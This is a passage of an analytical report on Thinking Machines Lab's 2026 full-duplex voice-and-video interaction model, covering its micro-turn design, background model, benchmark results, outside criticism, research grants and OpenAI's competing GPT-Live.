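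Harnesses are improving, though. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes a "semantic" mode in which a trained classifier estimates from the user's words whether they have finished. According to OpenAI's technical reference, if the user trails off with "uhhm", the classifier gives a low probability that they have finished and the system waits longer, which may add delay. A better classifier can reduce accidental interruptions, but it can't make the assistant interrupt on purpose, because it decides only when a turn has ended.

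The lab concluded that interactivity "must be part of the model itself". It relied on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that general AI methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge. The lab expects hand-built turn-taking to lose in the same way. It argued that if interactivity is part of the model, enlarging the model will make it both more intelligent and a better collaborator.

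Sutton's essay doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI's classifier was also trained on data. Engineers can follow Sutton's advice and still train a separate model for turn-taking. The lab said it expected interactivity to improve with model size, but its own larger models were still too slow to hold a live conversation, and it had shown a model of only one size.

The lab's argument got some support in June, when *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026) described another model that handles interaction itself and passes harder problems to a slower one. The model's developers write that they came to the same view independently and at about the same time. They kept the model to about 8 billion parameters so that other people could run and fine-tune it. Their work makes the lab's general idea more credible, but it also suggests that a company doesn't need a very large model to pursue it.

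### Micro-turns

TML-Interaction-Small divides time into 200-millisecond slices, which the lab calls micro-turns. In each one, the model takes in any sound, video and text that has arrived, then produces the next 200 milliseconds of output, which may be speech, text or silence. These slices of input and output alternate in one sequence. A turn-based model also works through a single sequence, but a single input may be a whole speech and a single output a whole essay.

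The software engineer Goedecke pointed out in *Thinking Machines and interaction models* that the model switches very quickly between reading tokens and writing them, rather than listening and speaking at once. Like every language model, it does only one at any instant. The user barely notices because the microphone keeps recording and the loudspeaker keeps playing while the model calculates. The model must on average finish reading one slice and writing the next within 200 milliseconds, or the delay grows. Goedecke thought he could see this in the lab's video, where the model sometimes hesitated for an uncomfortable half-second.

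Suppose a user says "Book a table for six on Friday", pauses for one second, and adds "no, make that Saturday". With three seconds of speech, the remark lasts four seconds, or 20 micro-turns. The table compares an interaction model with a silence detector that ends a turn after 500 milliseconds of silence, the value in OpenAI's example settings.

| Time | Micro-turns | The user | System with a silence detector | Interaction model |
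|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.8 s | 1–9 | "Book a table for six on Friday" | Records the speech | Reads each slice and outputs silence |
| 1.8 to 2.8 s | 10–14 | Pauses | Ends the turn at 2.3 s and starts preparing an answer about Friday | Can choose in each of five slices whether to wait, murmur "mm-hm" or answer |
| 2.8 to 4.0 s | 15–20 | "no, make that Saturday" | Detects new speech and abandons the answer, perhaps after starting to speak | Reads the correction as it arrives, even if it is already speaking |
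| After 4.0 s | 21 onwards | Waits | Ends the second turn at 4.5 s, then prepares another answer | Can answer about Saturday within a few slices |

A developer could set the detector to wait 1.2 seconds instead. The system would then stay silent through this pause, but it would also wait at least 1.2 seconds before every reply, even after a "yes". OpenAI's semantic mode might do worse in this case, because "Book a table for six on Friday" is a complete sentence, and the classifier would probably classify the user as finished.

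An interaction model could make the same mistake. It has more information, including the user's words, tone of voice and perhaps the sight of them checking a calendar, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will wait. Its clearer advantage is that it can take in what the user says while it is talking. If it starts to confirm Friday and the user says "no", it can change its answer mid-sentence.

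*Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (September 2026) measured how often several systems spoke too soon in 100 customer-service scenarios. A conventional chain of separate components answered at a suitable moment in every scenario, but it also spoke too soon in 33 per cent of turns, because speakers often pause before they have finished. Gander, the researchers' own full-duplex model with 9 billion parameters, did so in 8 per cent. This supports the lab's view of harnesses, although the researchers were testing their own product. But OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, a commercial system that relies on turn detection, spoke too soon in only 13.5 per cent, which suggests that a good harness can avoid most of the errors of a crude one.

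The 200-millisecond slices can delay the model's response to interruptions. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) calls for an assistant to fall silent within roughly 200 milliseconds of the user's breaking in, and it classifies designs that keep talking until the end of a fixed chunk as only apparently full-duplex. If a user interrupts TML-Interaction-Small at the start of a slice, almost 200 milliseconds pass before the model receives the sound, and it then needs time to calculate a response. It would probably miss the survey's limit fairly often. The standard is easier to meet for ordinary changes of speaker, where the survey puts the normal gap at 200 to 600 milliseconds, or one to three micro-turns.

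Shorter slices would let the model react sooner but leave less time for the calculation in each one. Moshi, an earlier full-duplex speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, works in steps of 80 milliseconds, according to *Okay, But Please Don’t Stop Talking*, an article on its design. Short steps are easier to manage with a model much smaller than Thinking Machines Lab's.

### Sound, pictures and the server

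Many systems that accept sound and images start with a language model trained on text and add an encoder for each new kind of input. An encoder is a separate, often large network already trained to convert recordings or images into a form the language model can use. Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription model, is a common choice for sound. Thinking Machines Lab instead designed its model around continuous sound and video first, because live conversation has the tightest time limits.

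The lab therefore left out the large encoders, a design it calls "encoder-free early fusion". Sound enters in a format called dMel, which splits each moment of a recording into bands from low to high pitch and rounds the loudness of each band to one of a few levels. The model cuts pictures into squares of 40 by 40 pixels, and a small network turns each square into a list of numbers. These go into the main network together with the text. A component called a flow-matching decoder produces speech by turning random noise step by step into the sound of a voice. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the lab trained the main network, the picture component and the decoder together from scratch.

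Leaving out the encoders saves time in every slice. It also meant that the lab had to teach the model to recognise speech and objects from scratch, without reusing what an existing encoder had learned from a large training set. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* suggested that such light processing might lose some fine visual detail, such as text. That would matter for spotting a bug on a programmer's screen, one of the uses the lab had in mind.

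The mixture-of-experts design also reduces delay, since only 12 billion parameters are active for each token. The server still has to hold all 276 billion in memory, so the model is too large for a phone or laptop.

Ordinary server software would handle micro-turns badly because it is designed for occasional long requests. A ten-minute voice conversation might normally contain a few dozen of these, but at five slices a second it produces 3,000 tiny ones. The lab wrote a feature for "streaming sessions", which keeps the conversation so far in the GPU's memory and appends each new slice. It contributed this feature to SGLang, a free program that many companies use to run language models, so outsiders could examine at least one part of the system.

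### The background model

The interaction model must produce output every 200 milliseconds, so it can't pause to reason at length. The lab therefore added a slower model, which it calls the background model, to reason, search the web and use other software while the interaction model continues the conversation.

Suppose a user who is packing a suitcase asks which of two train routes would be cheaper next week. The interaction model sends the background model the whole conversation rather than only the question, so the background model also receives the user's remark from five minutes earlier about hating to change trains. If the search takes 30 seconds, the interaction model can keep talking about the packing for 150 micro-turns. The background model returns its findings piece by piece. They enter the interaction model's input stream much as sound and video do, and the interaction model mentions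 them at a suitable moment.

Goedecke liked this way of returning results but doubted that the rest of the system would work as smoothly. The faster, less capable model has to identify which questions are too hard for it, and other AI companies have found that difficult. It may also give a poor answer at once and then have to correct it when the better one arrives. He also suggested that the background model was an easy way to raise the lab's test scores. On one test of reasoning about spoken questions, the score rose from about 76 per cent to 96 per cent when the lab switched that model on.

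That result also complicates the lab's argument. The lab criticised other companies for joining separate components together, yet a good part of its own system's intelligence came from a separate component. The lab would presumably reply that its interaction model determines when to call the separate component and when to report back, whereas in a harness a simpler program makes those decisions. That difference is real, but it means the lab had moved only the timing of a conversation into the main model and left the hard reasoning outside it.

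*Built-In Conversational Interactivity* argues for keeping the two models separate, as the startup Vocal Bridge does. Any voice model can then call on any reasoning model without any training. But the system remains turn-based and can respond no faster than the voice service it uses. (Andrew Ng founded both DeepLearning.AI and the fund that invested in Vocal Bridge, as the article partly discloses.) The article also states that Thinking Machines Lab trained its two models jointly. Goedecke assumed instead that any ordinary language model could serve as the background model. The lab's post doesn't make clear which is correct.

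### The demonstrations

Most of the lab's videos showed one ability at a time. In one that AI Directory describes, a person tells a story and the model calls out whenever they mention an animal. This would be trivial for a chatbot given the finished story, but to do it live, the model has to follow the meaning of the speech and talk over the speaker without treating each of its own remarks as the start of a new turn.

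In another video, the model watches someone through a camera and tells them when they slouch. As with the push-ups, a silence detector would have no pause in speech to detect. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* mentions a similar case, where the model speaks up when a friend walks into the frame. These demonstrations depended more than the others on the combination of video and full-duplex speech, which Goedecke thought was the new part of the system.

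He was less impressed by the live translation, in which the model speaks one language while the user is still speaking another. He called it "at least a little shady" to emphasise this, since full-duplex audio models can generally translate in real time. The lab had cited a specialised translation model from OpenAI among the existing exceptions to turn-based design.

The lab also claimed that the model has a direct sense of elapsed time, which follows fairly naturally from its design. An ordinary language model receives words without any indication of how long the user took over them, but every micro-turn of TML-Interaction-Small represents 200 milliseconds. A reminder requested for four minutes from now is therefore due 1,200 micro-turns later. In the announcement video, the model drew a bar chart of how quickly people typically react to different signals while talking about the figures.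 The chart illustrated what the lab calls generative UI, meaning that the model makes pictures or controls for the screen during the conversation.

The lab chose all these examples, and viewers could not know how many attempts each had taken. The videos were good evidence that the system could do such things at least once, but they could not show how often it would interrupt when nobody wanted it to, which may matter more to someone who works with it all day.

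### The limits the lab admitted

The lab was fairly open about several weaknesses, including difficulty with long conversations. Continuous sound and video fill the model's context, the earlier material it can take into account. At roughly 150 spoken words a minute, a transcript of a ten-minute conversation has about 1,500 words. The same ten minutes take 3,000 micro-turns, each of which adds sound, and perhaps pictures, to the context.

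Images quickly enlarge the context. The lab didn't disclose its image size or rate, but as an illustration, a modest image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 192 squares of 40 by 40. At one image a second, the context would hold 115,200 squares after ten minutes. As the context grows, it takes up more GPU memory, and the attention calculation for each new slice must cover more earlier material in the same 200 milliseconds. The lab wrote that the model handled short and medium-length sessions well but that very long ones needed careful management. It didn't say how long a session could last before quality fell.

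The model also needs a reliable internet connection. A half-second delay does no harm in a text chat, but it spans two and a half of the model's micro-turns, during which the model must produce output without knowing what the user is doing. The lab admitted that a bad connection makes the experience much worse, and hoped to reduce the problem by training the model to cope with late input.

The lab's larger models were too slow to serve this way, but it planned to release larger ones later in the year. (*JoyAI-VL-Interaction* reverses this, describing the 276-billion-parameter model as the smallest that the lab could serve fast enough.) The lab also wrote that it had "just scratched the surface" of how background models could work with the interaction model.

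The preview's list of limits had little detail on safety. The lab called real-time interfaces "an exciting area of research for both alignment and safety" and said it was collecting feedback and considering research grants. Eight days later, *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) offered outside researchers $100,000 each, plus $25,000 in credit for Tinker. The lab wanted them to study, among other questions, how to detect dangerous requests and behaviour across sound, video and text, and respond in time.

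Screening for harmful content is particularly hard with this kind of model. A company that runs a turn-based chatbot can check the complete request before the model answers and the complete answer before the user sees it. TML-Interaction-Small may have spoken the first half of a sentence before it has produced the second, so a checking program would have to intervene while the model was talking. A user could also make a harmful request by combining harmless-sounding speech with an object held up to the camera. The lab reported that the model refused 99 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, but a high score on that test is weak evidence of how well the model handles these problems of timing and combination.

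In the grants announcement, the lab also invited work on fair, independent tests of real-time interaction, and on ways for people to steer an autonomous agent while it works. The second topic is close to the centre of the lab's argument. In May it had shown people talking with a model during stories, exercises and translations, but it opened its post with a complaint about professional work, where an agent may spend hours on a task while its user waits without taking part.

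### What the lab left out

*Built-In Conversational Interactivity* lists the main omissions: the training data and methods, the model's knowledge cutoff, its context size, its price, and the design of the background model. The context size would have shown how serious the problem with long sessions was. The price matters because the model watches continuously and goes through five micro-turns every second, using computing power even during silence. A chatbot costs its owner almost nothing while the user thinks.

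Without knowing the amount of training data, outsiders also could not use the rule of thumb for pre-training to estimate how much computing the model had needed. In the reading notes *Native Interaction Models*, jianyuh (2026) observes that the lab's earlier posts were about training models, while this one was about serving, or running a finished model for its users. The lab explained in some detail how to make a large model respond five times a second, but revealed much less about how the model had learned when to speak, the ability the whole argument depends on.

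VentureBeat also raised the question of whether the lab would publish the model's weights. The lab had earlier promised to include substantial open-source components in its releases, but it did not mention release terms for this model in the May post.

### What the preview revealed about the lab

"We train an interaction model from scratch" was the post's most important statement for anyone who had wondered over the winter whether the lab could build a competitive model. Until then the lab had publicly worked only with other companies' models. It had now trained a 276-billion-parameter network, and its remark about larger models that were too slow to serve indicates that it had pre-trained at least some of those too. It did this while losing three co-founders. The only evidence for the claim is the lab's own statement, and because the lab disclosed nothing about the data, "from scratch" does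 not rule out training material that came from other companies' models.

*Built-In Conversational Interactivity* found the model to be by far the largest built for live interaction, among those whose size is public. The most similar competitor, MiniCPM-o 4.5 from the open-source group OpenBMB, has 9 billion parameters. Goedecke estimated that the lab's model has about 40 times as many total parameters as Moshi, though perhaps only twice as many active ones. He considered the scale and the addition of video the lab's biggest technical achievement, more so than the full-duplex conversation that the videos emphasised.

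He also said clearly that it was "not a frontier model", meaning it didn't compete with the most capable systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The lab had chosen to compete in a different area, where it could claim to lead without having the most intelligent model. This choice suited Murati's background. Before OpenAI, she had led product and engineering at Leap Motion, a company that let people control computers with hand movements, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). At a Bloomberg conference in June, she said she wanted AI systems to be "more like a tandem bike" than machines that advance on their own and leave people behind.

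The lab has since described interaction models as a "long-term bet", but in its July essay it also promised models that organisations can own and retrain. Hayek's point about local knowledge supports both projects. Staff can pass on what they know by talking to a model as they work, or their company can fine-tune one on their records, which doesn't require the model to speak, watch or answer within half a second. The lab already sold fine-tuning through Tinker, so with the preview it was asking people to believe that live conversation would add enough to justify training a new kind of model.

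Semafor observed that better voice models were a priority across the industry and that the top laboratories could simply release something similar. OpenAI did so that summer with GPT-Live.

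## The preview's test results and reception, May and June 2026

Thinking Machines Lab used test scores as well as videos to support its case for interaction models. It compared TML-Interaction-Small with four voice models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and said its model was the first to combine strong intelligence with strong interactivity. Outsiders could question the lab's choice of tests, but they could not repeat its measurements because they had no access to the model.

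The two most important rivals were recent. Google launched Gemini-3.1-flash-live in March 2026 and OpenAI launched GPT-Realtime-2 in May, according to *Built-In Conversational Interactivity*. Developers can set how much either model reasons, meaning how much intermediate working it writes out before it answers. More reasoning tends to improve the answer but delays it, so the lab gave results for both a minimal and a high setting. These are its main figures:

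| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | GPT-Realtime-2, highest | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a reply, in seconds (FD-bench v1) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Handling interruptions and other voices (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 45.5 |
| Spoken tasks that need other software, % done at first attempt (FD-bench v3) | 68.0 with background model | 52.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
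| Long spoken conversations, % (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 | 36.1 |
| Spoken reasoning questions, % (BigBench Audio) | 75.7 alone, 96.5 with background model | 71.8 | 96.6 (at "high", not the highest setting) | 71.3 | 96.6 |
| Questions about video, % (QIVD) | 54.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.7 | 56.1 |

### Speed and turn-taking

FD-bench is the lab's short name for Full-Duplex-Bench, a public series of tests of conversational timing. According to *TASTE2* (2026), a study of another speech model, the first version checks whether a model waits while the user pauses, gives brief signs of attention such as "mm-hm", replies promptly once the user has finished, and stops when the user breaks in. The lab's 0.40-second result measures only the promptness of replies, which the benchmark tests on recordings of natural conversations.

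The model's delay of 0.40 seconds equals two of its micro-turns and is within the normal range for people. Most press reports compared it with GPT-Realtime-2, whose delay was about three times as long. But the lab's advantage over the fastest rivals was less than a fifth of a second. Gemini took 0.57 seconds, and OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-1.5 took 0.59, half as long as its successor.

A model can also reply quickly by speaking before the user has finished. To detect this, the first version of the benchmark counts how often a model starts talking when the user has only paused. The lab did not publish its result on that part, although one of its main complaints about silence detectors was that they lead models to speak too soon. The published delay therefore can't show whether the lab's model is better at waiting for users to finish.

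Version 1.5 is more relevant to the lab's argument. It tests the model with recordings in which a user interrupts it, murmurs agreement, speaks to someone else in the room, or talks while other people are speaking in the background. A good assistant should stop for the interruption, keep talking through the murmur, and ignore speech meant for others. Silence detectors handle this badly because all four situations involve speech. The lab's average score was 77.8, much higher than any rival's.

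Reports of Gemini's score on this test differ because the lab gave two scores. VentureBeat used the 54.3 from minimal reasoning, while *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* used the 45.5 from high reasoning. The 54.3 is the fairer comparison, and the lab still scored 23.5 points higher. But VentureBeat overstated the lead when it wrote that the lab had nearly doubled its main competitors' scores. The lab's score was about 1.7 times GPT-Realtime-2's and 1.4 times Gemini's.

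The recordings limit what such a score can show. If the model says "sorry, go on", a person will usually go on, but a recording keeps playing whatever the model says. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) argues that a full-duplex model's performance depends partly on how its partner behaves, so one fixed examiner cannot measure it fully. Version 2 of Full-Duplex-Bench partly deals with this by using one of OpenAI's voice models as an examiner that can ask follow-up questions and interrupt. The lab reported results for versions 1, 1.5 and 3, but not for version 2.

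### Intelligence, video and safety

The lab measured intelligence mainly with Audio MultiChallenge, which tests reasoning and instruction-following over several turns of spoken conversation. The score is the share of conversations in which the model meets every requirement. TML-Interaction-Small scored 43.4 per cent, higher than the rivals that answered without much reasoning. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 48.5 per cent at its highest setting, but at that setting it took four times as long to reply in the delay test, which may outweigh the higher score in live conversation.

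The lab also called its model "more intelligent than any non thinking model", but its other results give that claim little support. On BigBench Audio, a set of reasoning questions asked aloud, the interaction model alone scored 75.7 per cent, while GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 81.4. On a spoken test of following precise instructions, it scored 82.1 per cent against 81.7 for GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal reasoning, nearly a tie. The rivals' scores on Audio MultiChallenge and BigBench Audio came from two outside companies, Scale AI and Artificial Analysis, so differences in how each party ran the tests may account for some of the gaps. A safer claim is that the model was about as intelligent as other fast voice models and much better at managing a conversation.

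The lab's model did worse on video than the demonstrations suggested. The video test, QIVD, uses short clips in which someone does something in front of a camera and asks a question about it. The model answered 54.0 per cent correctly, behind Alibaba's Qwen model at 59.0 and ahead of only GPT-Realtime-1.5. The score is consistent with The Decoder's worry that the lab's light processing of images might lose detail, but it doesn't show why the model fell behind.

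The model's 99 per cent refusal rate on HarmBench was within a point of every rival's. Thinking Machines Lab ran the test in text, so the score does not measure how the model responds to harmful requests made aloud. The lab had trained the model for such requests, using a text-to-speech program to create examples of refusals that sound natural in conversation and an automated system to generate difficult exchanges lasting many turns. The lab published no score for spoken refusals or for long conversations.

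### The lab's own tests

The lab argued that existing benchmarks missed much of what was new about its model, so it wrote two tests and adapted three video tests by other researchers.

In TimeSpeak, the user asks the model to speak at particular times, such as saying when to breathe in and out every four seconds. In CueSpeak, the model has to respond to something in the user's speech, for instance by supplying the right word whenever the user slips into another language. A separate language model grades the answers and gives credit only if both the meaning and the timing are right. Thinking Machines Lab reported 64.7 per cent for its own model on TimeSpeak and 81.7 per cent on CueSpeak. GPT-Realtime-2, at minimal reasoning, scored 4.3 and 2.9 per cent.

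OpenAI's scores are so low because its system normally speaks only when its harness detects that the user's turn has ended. After the request about breathing, it can say "Of course" and perhaps "breathe in", but nothing prompts it to speak again four seconds later. The lab also designed the CueSpeak examples so that a model must talk over the user to get full marks. A system that takes turns was bound to fail these tests. The scores are good evidence that the lab's model can do something new, but not that it is twenty times better at anything customers already use GPT-Realtime-2 for.

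The video tests have the same bias, since commercial voice systems detect turns from sound alone. RepCount-A shows someone repeating an exercise while the model counts aloud, and the model passes if its final count is within one of the true number. In ProactiveVideoQA, the answer to a question appears partway through a clip, so the model has to stay quiet until then. In Charades, the model says "start" and "stop" as an action begins and ends. The score is the time covered by both the model's interval and the true one, divided by the time covered by either. If someone sweeps the floor from second 10 to second 20, and the model marks seconds 12 to 22, the score is 8 seconds divided by 12, or about 0.67.

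The lab's own results on two of these tests were modest. Its model counted repetitions to within one in only about a third of the RepCount-A videos. GPT-Realtime-2 did so in about 1 per cent, but the lab's result would still not satisfy a user who wants push-ups counted. On ProactiveVideoQA, the lab's model scored in the low thirties out of 100, while a model that never speaks scores 25. The videos of the model counting exercises and correcting posture therefore showed it at its best.

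The lab wrote, "No existing model can meaningfully perform any of these tasks." This is plausible for commercial voice products but too broad for all models, since the same post lists several academic prototypes that decide for themselves when to comment on a video. Wang et al. (2026) trained one of these, *MMDuet2*, on 52,000 videos and reported the best results so far on ProactiveVideoQA, the benchmark the lab adapted. However, MMDuet2 avoids some of the difficulty by writing its comments. A spoken comment takes time to deliver and may overlap with the user's speech.

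Later work confirms that speaking up at the right moment is hard. *EgoVoice* (2026) tested models that guide people through tasks using a camera that shows the user's point of view. Off-the-shelf models did poorly. A conventional chain of components often started speaking at a reasonable moment but talked too long, and in 62 per cent of the matched cases the user began the step before the advice ended. Even a model trained for the job scored only 0.274 on a 0-to-1 scale that penalises both missed moments and unnecessary remarks.

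### Goedecke's criticism

Goedecke wrote the most detailed criticism, dividing the preview into work that was not new, "slightly-questionable benchmark gaming" and a real technical advance.

He considered full-duplex conversation old, along with the micro-turns, interruptions and live translation that depend on it. He thought the lab emphasised these features because they impress people outside the field, and because a company with $2 billion of investors' money was under great pressure to show an advance. He also thought developers could fairly easily make existing full-duplex models hand difficult questions to a slower model. The lab's post supports this point, since it credits three earlier systems for the idea.

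John Schulman, the lab's chief scientist, gave a different reason for showing familiar tasks. In comments summarised by Latent Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers, he said that many tasks that used to need a specialised system need no extra training once a model takes in continuous sound, video and text. In this view, translation was one example of a general ability. Schulman was not replying to Goedecke, and the lab does not appear to have publicly answered the criticism.

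Goedecke suspected that the background model was an easy way to raise scores on BigBench Audio and FD-bench v3. With that model switched on, the lab came within 0.1 points of the best rivals on BigBench Audio and, in his words, "barely" beat GPT-Realtime-2 on FD-bench v3. He admitted that his suspicion was the uncharitable reading. The charitable reading was that any model fast enough for live conversation needs some way to hand off hard problems. He thought both were probably true.

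The lab marked every score that used the background model and gave the BigBench Audio result both with and without it, so "gaming" seems too strong a word. But it also put the marked scores in a column for "instant" models, beside rivals that had been doing very little reasoning, which made its lead look larger. On FD-bench v3, the lab led GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest setting by less than two points on response quality and by ten points on tasks completed at the first attempt, so "barely" is right only for response quality.

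The objection also does not apply to the lab's best results, the reply delay and the 77.8 on FD-bench v1.5, since the lab did not mark either as using the background model. *DuplexOmni* (2026) describes another system with a fast part for conversation and a slower part for reasoning. When its developers substituted a weaker reasoning model, the BigBench Audio score fell from 77.2 to 50.3 per cent, while the interaction score fell only from 72.6 to 72.1. Removing the reasoning model cut the scores to 22.2 and 65.2. If the lab's system behaves similarly, a bought-in reasoning model could explain much of its intelligence score but little of its skill at taking turns.

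Goedecke acknowledged the model's scale and use of video as an advance. He wrote that other full-duplex developers "aren't doing video because they can't", but the much smaller MiniCPM-o 4.5 had already combined speech and video in February. He called the system a scaled-up version of models like Moshi with "a real model bolted on", but thought that something like this approach had to be right. He was glad that a well-funded lab was working on something other than a smarter chatbot.

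### Attempts to check the results

No independent test of TML-Interaction-Small seems to have appeared. In October, five months after the preview, *DuplexLedger* (2026) tested how well full-duplex models remember a conversation. It compared five publicly available systems, including Moshi, PersonaPlex and MiniCPM-o 4.5, but not the lab's model. These were the smaller models that the lab had said it could surpass.

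In *Thoughts on Thinking Machine's Interaction Model*, a developer named Zhang tested the lab's argument by trying to reproduce its demonstrations with existing products. Zhang used a home-made assistant called Walkie-Talkie, in which OpenAI's voice model handles the conversation and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does the slower work in the background.

The results were mixed. When Zhang told a story and asked the assistant to count the animals, it counted the deer on time but made mistakes with the sheep, the coyote and the capybara. It translated well but usually needed Zhang to pause. When explicitly told to translate simultaneously, it did start speaking over Zhang. In a trivia game with a time limit, the background agent set the alarm correctly and the voice announced that time was up, but the assistant then continued the game because it still had recorded speech waiting to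 play. It did very well at charting Uber's earnings while talking about them.

Zhang concluded that interactivity does not have to be part of the model, since users care only about the experience, and a good harness might provide it. The trivia game counts against this conclusion, because both models in Zhang's system did their jobs and the connection between them failed, which is the weakness the lab had described. Zhang also admitted to adapting to OpenAI's model, whereas the lab's model seemed to adapt to its user. Still, one person's spare-time project matched the chart demonstration and came close on some others, which suggests that a large company with a better harness could have come closer. The trials were informal, and Zhang could compare them only with videos the lab had chosen.

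### How the press read the preview

Early coverage was mostly favourable and relied heavily on the lab's own figures. The Decoder judged that the benchmarks "suggest the approach works", but described the company as a startup with something to prove after its failed funding round and the departures. Latent Space was much more enthusiastic. It wrote that the model "immediately advances the state of the art" in real-time voice, and urged readers to look past the numbers to the recorded samples. It thought the lab's examples were much closer to real use than OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o, an earlier voice model.

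VentureBeat suggested that businesses could use the model to watch a factory or laboratory and speak up as soon as it sees a safety violation, or to handle customer-service calls, murmuring "I see" while a caller complains. The model is far from ready for safety monitoring, because it miscounts exercises in about two-thirds of videos in the repetition-counting test. VentureBeat nevertheless cited that test as a sign that the model could act as "a real-time auditor for high-stakes physical tasks".

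Semafor joked that Murati had a product for anyone who had ever wished their AI would interrupt them more, and asked whether the lab could offer something different enough to draw users away from OpenAI and Anthropic. It thought the top laboratories could simply follow, as OpenAI soon did with GPT-Live. Goedecke's admiration for the engineering is some reason to think the design would be hard to copy, but the difficulty he described was making a large model run fast, and OpenAI and Google had far more engineers and computers for that than Thinking Machines Lab.

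### Murati's June interview

Murati discussed the model in early June at Bloomberg's technology conference. Observer called it her first media interview since founding the lab, and *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) described it as her first major public appearance in 18 months.

There she said she wanted AI systems to be like a tandem bike, and that she had "very high conviction" that this was the way to keep building frontier AI. On a tandem, both riders pedal and neither can get ahead of the other. The comparison suits the interaction model, which stays with the user from moment to moment, better than the background model, which searches or reasons by itself. The lab had written in May that it also wanted to push such independent work to the frontier.

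Much of the interview was about OpenAI. Murati said the company would have "imploded" without her during Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, and that nobody had made a plan for the transition. She concluded that the governance of an AI company "should not hinge on one person". This is hard to reconcile with Rumage's report that her vote at Thinking Machines Lab outweighs those of all the other directors. She also said that involving more people in AI requires sharing knowledge and tools, and that this was partly why her lab had taken a more open approach. The lab's research posts and Tinker fit that description, but in June outsiders still could not use or inspect the model she was promoting.

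### The research grants

The lab had acknowledged that good tests were scarce, and hoped the $100,000 grants it announced on 19 May would help produce more. It wrote that the open research community was "uniquely positioned to contribute independent, fair evaluations" of real-time interaction. Besides the work on safety and on steering agents, it invited research on using generated pictures and web pages to explain complicated results.

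Applicants had until 19 June to send a budget and a summary of no more than three pages. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Interactivity Research Grants*, the lab would review the proposals within a week and support the chosen projects for up to six months, including with access to models. One criterion for proposed tests was whether the scores would capture the ability they were meant to measure. Access to the models could have made grant holders the first outsiders able to check the figures in the May post.

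The grant conditions, however, gave the lab considerable control over what researchers could publish. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), researchers own their work, and the lab encourages them to publish it under an open licence. But if the work uses material from the lab or refers to the company, they must send the lab a copy and wait for its written approval before publishing. An evaluation of TML-Interaction-Small could hardly avoid mentioning the company, so the rule as written let the lab veto the independent evaluations it had asked for. Companies often ask to see research before publication to protect confidential information, and the lab may never have meant to block unfavourable results. It could also agree different terms with a particular university.

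By early December the lab did not appear to have named any recipients. If it kept to its timetable, it chose them in late June, and six-month projects would finish around the end of the year.

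## OpenAI's full-duplex voice models, July to September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-Live in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, 58 days after the lab's preview. Its structure is similar to that of the lab's system. GPT-Live can listen while it talks, and it passes harder questions to a second model while the conversation continues.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes two earlier designs. The first ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence to transcribe the user's speech, write an answer and read it aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound within one model but still detected turns by silence. OpenAI criticised this reliance on silence in much the same terms as Thinking Machines Lab had in May. GPT‑Live processes sound continuously, including while it speaks. Many times a second, it selects whether to start speaking, keep listening, murmur "mhmm",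 interrupt or call another program.

The lab had compared its model mainly with GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released to developers on 7 May, four days before the preview. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) described its gains in reasoning and in using other software. The comparison was up to date in May, but within two months OpenAI had a product with a different design. ChatGPT's voice mode was much older than GPT-Realtime-2. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, traced it to the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

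Paying subscribers received GPT-Live-1, and other users received a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. Subscribers can choose how long the background model reasons. Atty Eleti, who leads the ChatGPT Voice product, said at a press briefing reported by Quartz that he had talked with the voice model for 30 to 40 minutes at a time on walks. Long sessions were a weakness of Thinking Machines Lab's model, but that model also takes in video.

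On 10 September OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the voice model costs $0.05 a minute, and the developer pays separately for a background model, which may come from another company. A business might choose a cheap background model for bookings and a stronger one for complicated complaints. OpenAI had charged for GPT-Realtime-2 by the token, but charging by the minute suits a model that keeps working through silence.

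Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports that on 19 November OpenAI gave developers an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, and a standby mode at $0.02 a minute. The model stops after 5 to 60 seconds without activity and starts again when someone speaks. The technology site i-SCOOP calculated that, with the delay set to 10 seconds, the voice charge for an hour-long session with ten visitors and twelve minutes of talk falls from $3.00 to about $1.61. But a stopped model presumably can't speak up on its own after a long silence, which was one of the abilities the lab had most wanted to show.

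### The two systems side by side

| | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous input | Sound, video and text | Sound; users can also upload images and files |
| Output | Speech, text, and pictures or controls on the screen | Speech, with cards on the screen for weather, share prices and sport |
| What determines when it speaks | The model itself, every 200 milliseconds | The model itself, many times a second |
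| Background model | A slower model that the lab did not describe in detail | GPT-5.5 at launch; the developer's choice since September |
| How background work returns | Piece by piece, through the model's input stream | Into the conversation once the result is ready |
| Size | 276 billion parameters, 12 billion active | Undisclosed |
| Access at launch | Nobody outside the lab | ChatGPT users worldwide; developers from 10 September |

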